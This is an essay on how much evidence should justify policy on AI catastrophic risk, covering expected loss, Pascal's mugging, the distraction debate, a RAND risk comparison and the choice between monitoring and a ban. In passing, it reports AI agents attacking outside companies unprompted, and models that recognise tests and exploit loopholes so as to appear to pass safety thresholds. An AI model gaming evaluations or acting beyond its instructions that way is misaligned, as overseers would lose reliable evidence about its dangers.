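Emergency room staff treat a patient with chest pain as a possible heart attack until tests show otherwise, although most such patients aren't having one. A criminal court, by contrast, frees a defendant who is probably guilty if the prosecution can't prove it. The philosopher Heather Douglas used these examples to argue that the evidence people should demand depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) applies her point to AI. Two people could agree on how strong the evidence for an AI catastrophe is and still disagree about what to do, because one is more afraid of missing a disaster and the other of imposing a needless restriction.

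### Expected loss

Analysts usually compare a small, likely harm with a large, unlikely one by calculating the expected loss from each, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability.

Suppose a town faces two dangers. Each year the river has a one in ten chance of flooding and doing $5 million of damage, and the dam above the town has a one in 1,000 chance of failing and doing $2 billion of damage. The expected loss is $500,000 a year from the river and $2 million a year from the dam. An inspection programme that halved the chance of a dam failure would therefore be worth up to $1 million a year, even though the dam has a 90 per cent chance of lasting the century without inspections.

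The same calculation makes AI risk look serious even to people who think a catastrophe is very unlikely. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent works out to about 30 million expected deaths by 2100, roughly twice the toll of the first two years of Covid-19.

Price's slogan for this principle is "big bang, low bar", meaning that the bigger the possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He suggests using commercial aviation as a guide, where three serious accidents a year would be about one in every 10 million flights. He offers that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species.

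Measured by expected deaths, a limit of one in 10 million on the chance of human extinction is far too generous. That chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths, while the same chance of losing an airliner with 200 people on board amounts to 0.00002. To make AI as safe as the flight by this measure, engineers would have to reduce the chance of extinction to one in 400 trillion. Nobody could show that any technology was that safe, so a government that applied this standard strictly would have to forbid almost everything.

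### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) showed how badly the rule can go wrong. A mugger who has forgotten his gun stops the mathematician Blaise Pascal, who always chooses whatever gives the most expected happiness. The mugger offers to bring back ten times the money tomorrow if Pascal hands over his wallet now. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger will do so is perhaps one in 1,000. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the money, but Pascal says the larger promise is much harder to believe.

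So far, Pascal is reasoning well. Then the mugger claims to have magical powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and would use them to keep any promise at all, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 1 in 10¹⁶. Only now does the mugger name his price. He will give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days in return for a wallet worth one happy day. The expected gain is

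10¹⁸ / 10¹⁶ = 100 happy days,

so Pascal hands over the wallet.

Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*, and admitted that he had no satisfactory solution. Pascal seems to go wrong by giving a single probability for every possible promise, which lets the mugger choose the prize afterwards. But nobody has shown that the probability must always fall as fast as the prize grows. Pascal also ignores the equally baseless possibility that some other stranger will reward him for refusing. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues the story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his calculations.

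Extinction is less open to the mugger's trick if only people now alive count, because the number of possible victims is fixed. If each life is worth $10 million, removing a one in 10 quadrillion chance of losing all 8 billion people is worth $8. That limit no longer applies if future generations count too. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, with a billion people alive at a time and each living a century, about 10 quadrillion people are still to come. The same chance then amounts to one expected death, and removing it is worth $10 million. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a mugging that relies on plausible facts about the distant future instead of magic. A stranger in a pub asks Pascal for a pint, arguing from the minute chance that everyday actions affect the whole future of humanity.

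### What evidence takes a risk out of this category?

Price thinks the mugging objection doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities that experts claim are "very far from tiny". But the size of a probability doesn't show whether it is well founded. A mugger can claim a 10 per cent chance as easily as one in a quadrillion, and a tiny probability can be well founded, like the one astronomers have calculated for a giant asteroid impact.

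The source of a risk estimate matters more than its size. In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, Pascal has only the mugger's word to go on, and nothing that favours paying over refusing. He also never tries to find out more, though he could ask the mugger to perform a small piece of magic on the spot and would learn a great deal if the mugger refused.

Grey goo is still close to a Pascal's mugging by this standard, because there is no assembler to test. AI scenarios were probably in much the same position when I. J. Good wrote about them in 1965, but since then testers have measured how long a task AI systems can complete, and AI agents have attacked outside companies without being told to. Tests can also produce evidence against these scenarios, and some have, including a trial in which chatbots failed to turn beginners into virologists.

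The probability of a permanent loss of human control is still a guess. The case for funding tests is therefore much stronger than the case for shutting down an industry, because testing is cheap and its results would improve the guess.

### Does talk of doom crowd out present harms?

Money spent on one danger may come at the expense of another. Alfred Nordmann made this complaint about nanotechnology when he described ethical concern as a scarce resource that speculation wastes. The same complaint came up again in May 2023, after leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) answered that a priority has to be urgent as well as important. It argued that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might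 kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. This argument leaves out people who think the danger is ten years away and that preparing for it will take about as long.

Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, warned of "sci-fi" that is "dressed up as science" and asked people to attend to the harms AI already causes. In June 2023, an editorial in Nature argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build it, which helps technology companies attract investment and avoid regulation. The editorial also argued that this image lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

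*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks the distraction argument into its parts. Critics say that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, puts executives in charge of the debate, lets companies steer it towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. The paper examines whether each effect happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it takes attention away from present harms.

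They found little support for the argument. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risks, and signed several others on deepfakes and similar problems. They accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction.

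One of the paper's seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but readers can check the examples for themselves. The Californian example is weaker than it looks, because legislators spent months on SB 1047 before it was vetoed, and nobody knows what else they would have done with that time.

### An experiment with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the argument with three online experiments. The experiments ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans, along with 1,500 from Britain. People were randomly assigned either to a control group that read nothing or to read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. They then rated what AI was capable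 of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much those outcomes would matter.

Doomsday headlines made people more worried about an AI catastrophe. In two of the experiments, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, and in the first experiment that concern rose by 0.18 points. In every group in the third and largest experiment, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

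One result did fit the distraction argument. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had tested many hypotheses, which makes some chance findings likely, and after they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. No such drop appeared in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants, so chance is a reasonable explanation.

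The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about deepfakes. But people gave their answers soon after reading the headlines, and years of alarming coverage could have a different effect. More importantly, the people rating dangers didn't have to choose between them. They could give every danger nine out of ten, but a ministry that hires a specialist in extinction risks has one less salary for a specialist in fraud. To find out whether long-term risks draw resources away from present ones, researchers would have to follow grants, staff and legislative time over several years, and compare them with an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Hoes was suitably cautious in a statement from the University of Zurich, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

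Talk of extinction may not hold people's attention long enough to distract them from AI's present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that it has not produced sustained public pressure for regulation, partly because people avoid thinking about death. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. If they are right, people campaigning to prevent extinction have their own reason to take present harms seriously. Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that dealing with AI's current problems could also help prevent later ones. For instance, a law that lets outsiders inspect a company's models could help them find both a biased hiring program and a deceptive agent.

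### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the general problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which makes no policy recommendations.

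Governments have both overreacted and underreacted to risks when the evidence was incomplete. The American response to swine flu in 1976 was an overreaction. Early that year a new strain infected more than 200 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one, and experts thought it resembled the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. Some scientists suggested making a vaccine and storing it until the virus appeared elsewhere, but the government vaccinated about 45 million people that autumn. The virus never spread beyond the base, and the vaccine seems to have caused Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysing illness, in roughly one in 100,000 people who received it. The evidence for this risk was far stronger than it is for most AI scenarios, since the virus existed and had killed someone.

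Governments made the opposite mistake with asbestos by waiting to act, and many thousands of people died as a result. A British factory inspector reported in 1898 that the dust was harming workers, but Britain did not ban the last types of asbestos until 1999.

People who want proof of a risk before burdensome restrictions are imposed have a good case. The harm from a restriction is certain and starts immediately, and it includes the loss of cures and inventions that nobody will know they have missed. Rules can also remain after the reasons for them are gone, or protect large companies that can afford to comply from smaller competitors that can't.

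Critics of waiting for proof can reply that some proof would come too late to be useful. Britain could still ban asbestos after a century of delay, but nobody could correct a mistake that ended in extinction. Only the catastrophe itself would conclusively prove the final step of an AI doomsday scenario, so requiring that proof before acting amounts to deciding never to act.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different measures. It is reasonable to ask for strong evidence before a permanent ban, as we do before a criminal conviction. Less evidence is needed to require a company to test its models, just as a doctor can keep a patient in overnight for observation without a firm diagnosis.

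### Six dangers side by side

Governments have to weigh AI against other dangers with very different kinds of evidence. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, compared six of them for the US Department of Homeland Security, under a law that Congress had passed in 2022. Their RAND study found the following:

| Danger | How likely it is | Quality of the evidence |
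|---|---|---|
| Asteroid about 3 km wide | Once in about 10 million years | Craters and observed asteroids |
| Supervolcano | Once in about 15,000 years | Clear proof of past eruptions, less about global effects |
| Warming of more than 4°C | Less than 1% | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades |
| Nuclear war this century | From negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
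| Severe pandemic | Depends on human behaviour | Strong for natural outbreaks, little for engineered ones |
| AI catastrophe | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

The evidence in the table is weakest for AI and nearly as weak for engineered pandemics. Epidemiologists know well how diseases spread, but the table also covers the probability that somebody would make and release an engineered pathogen, which epidemiology cannot establish. The range for nuclear war is almost as wide as possible, yet few people conclude that governments should ignore nuclear weapons.

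The entry for AI describes the evidence as of 2024. The incidents of 2026 have added observations of how agents behave, but little evidence of how a catastrophe would unfold.

Willis and colleagues recommend detailed plans where the evidence is adequate and research where it isn't. For most of the dangers, they list ways to recover, such as evacuation or stockpiles, but for AI they write that recovery is "not applicable" because the possible paths and outcomes are so uncertain. That seems too pessimistic, because if an AI system shut down a power grid, hospitals would need the same generators they need after a storm.

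### From cheap measures to a halt

A better answer is in their own advice for uncertainty this deep, which is to look for measures that work tolerably well in many possible futures instead of the best measure for one predicted future. Backup generators, disease surveillance and a competent emergency service would help against several of the six dangers, while a spacecraft for deflecting asteroids would help against only one.

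*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) suggests programmes for disclosing problems with AI and a legal "safe harbor" to protect researchers who look for flaws in good faith. These measures would be worth having even if AI never threatened anyone's life.

Such measures are not enough on their own. A hospital generator, for example, would do nothing to stop an AI system that had already taken control. Swoboda and colleagues examine the opposing argument that AI is dangerous only in combination with human carelessness or malice, so people should fix those and forget about superintelligence. They reply that somebody still has to study the extreme scenarios to learn which kinds of carelessness matter most.

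Monitoring costs more, but it can tell a government when to do more. An invented example shows when it is worthwhile. Suppose a technology might cause a disaster costing $1,000 billion. A ban would prevent it for certain and would cost $20 billion. Monitoring costs $1 billion, and the government bans the technology only if monitors find the danger in time. If p is the chance that the technology is dangerous and d is the chance that monitors find this out in time, the expected cost of monitoring, in billions, is

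1 + p × [d × 20 + (1 − d) × 1,000].

The best choice depends on both numbers:

| | Do nothing | Ban now | Monitor first |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1%, d = 80% | $10 billion | $20 billion | $3.2 billion |
| p = 1%, d = 5% | $10 billion | $20 billion | $10.5 billion |
| p = 10%, d = 80% | $100 billion | $20 billion | $22.6 billion |

Monitoring is easily the best choice when the danger is unlikely and warnings usually come in time. If warnings almost never come in time, monitoring wastes money. If the danger is likely enough, an immediate ban is slightly cheaper than monitoring. People who dispute AI policy often argue only about how likely the danger is (p), but they may disagree just as much about how likely a warning is to come in time (d), which depends on how quickly AI improves. The calculation ignores false alarms, which would make monitoring somewhat more expensive.

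Warnings are useful only if somebody acts on them, so some companies say beforehand what they will do. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models. These plans often contain "if-then" commitments, under which a company promises specific safeguards if a test finds a specific dangerous ability. The commitments remain conditional, unlike the arguments Nordmann attacked, which treated a possibility as if it were already real.

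Companies have already acted on weaker evidence than that. Several added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help beginners make biological weapons. The laboratory trial with beginners suggests those safeguards may have been unnecessary. If so, the mistake did little harm, since the companies still released the models.

Agreed thresholds have two weaknesses. Most of the commitments are voluntary, so a company can rewrite one when it becomes inconvenient. The tests are also getting less reliable, because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes, so a model could cross a threshold and still appear to pass.

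Halting development gives up more than any other response. Willis and colleagues list a pause until safety protocols exist as one way to reduce the risk from AI, and the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023. The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA experiments was narrow, and the scientists had a fairly clear idea of what they needed to decide before resuming. The scientists who warned about mirror life want a halt with no end date. Such a halt is easier to justify for mirror life, which nobody has built and few people would miss, than for AI, which hundreds of millions of people already use every week.

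A halt to AI development would therefore need a more specific purpose than delay. Six months would be enough to repair a faulty test or secure a set of computers, and outsiders could check whether a company had done so. It would probably not be enough to work out how to control a superintelligence. A government that refused to let development resume until someone had worked this out would in effect be imposing a ban, and it should have the evidence that a ban requires.
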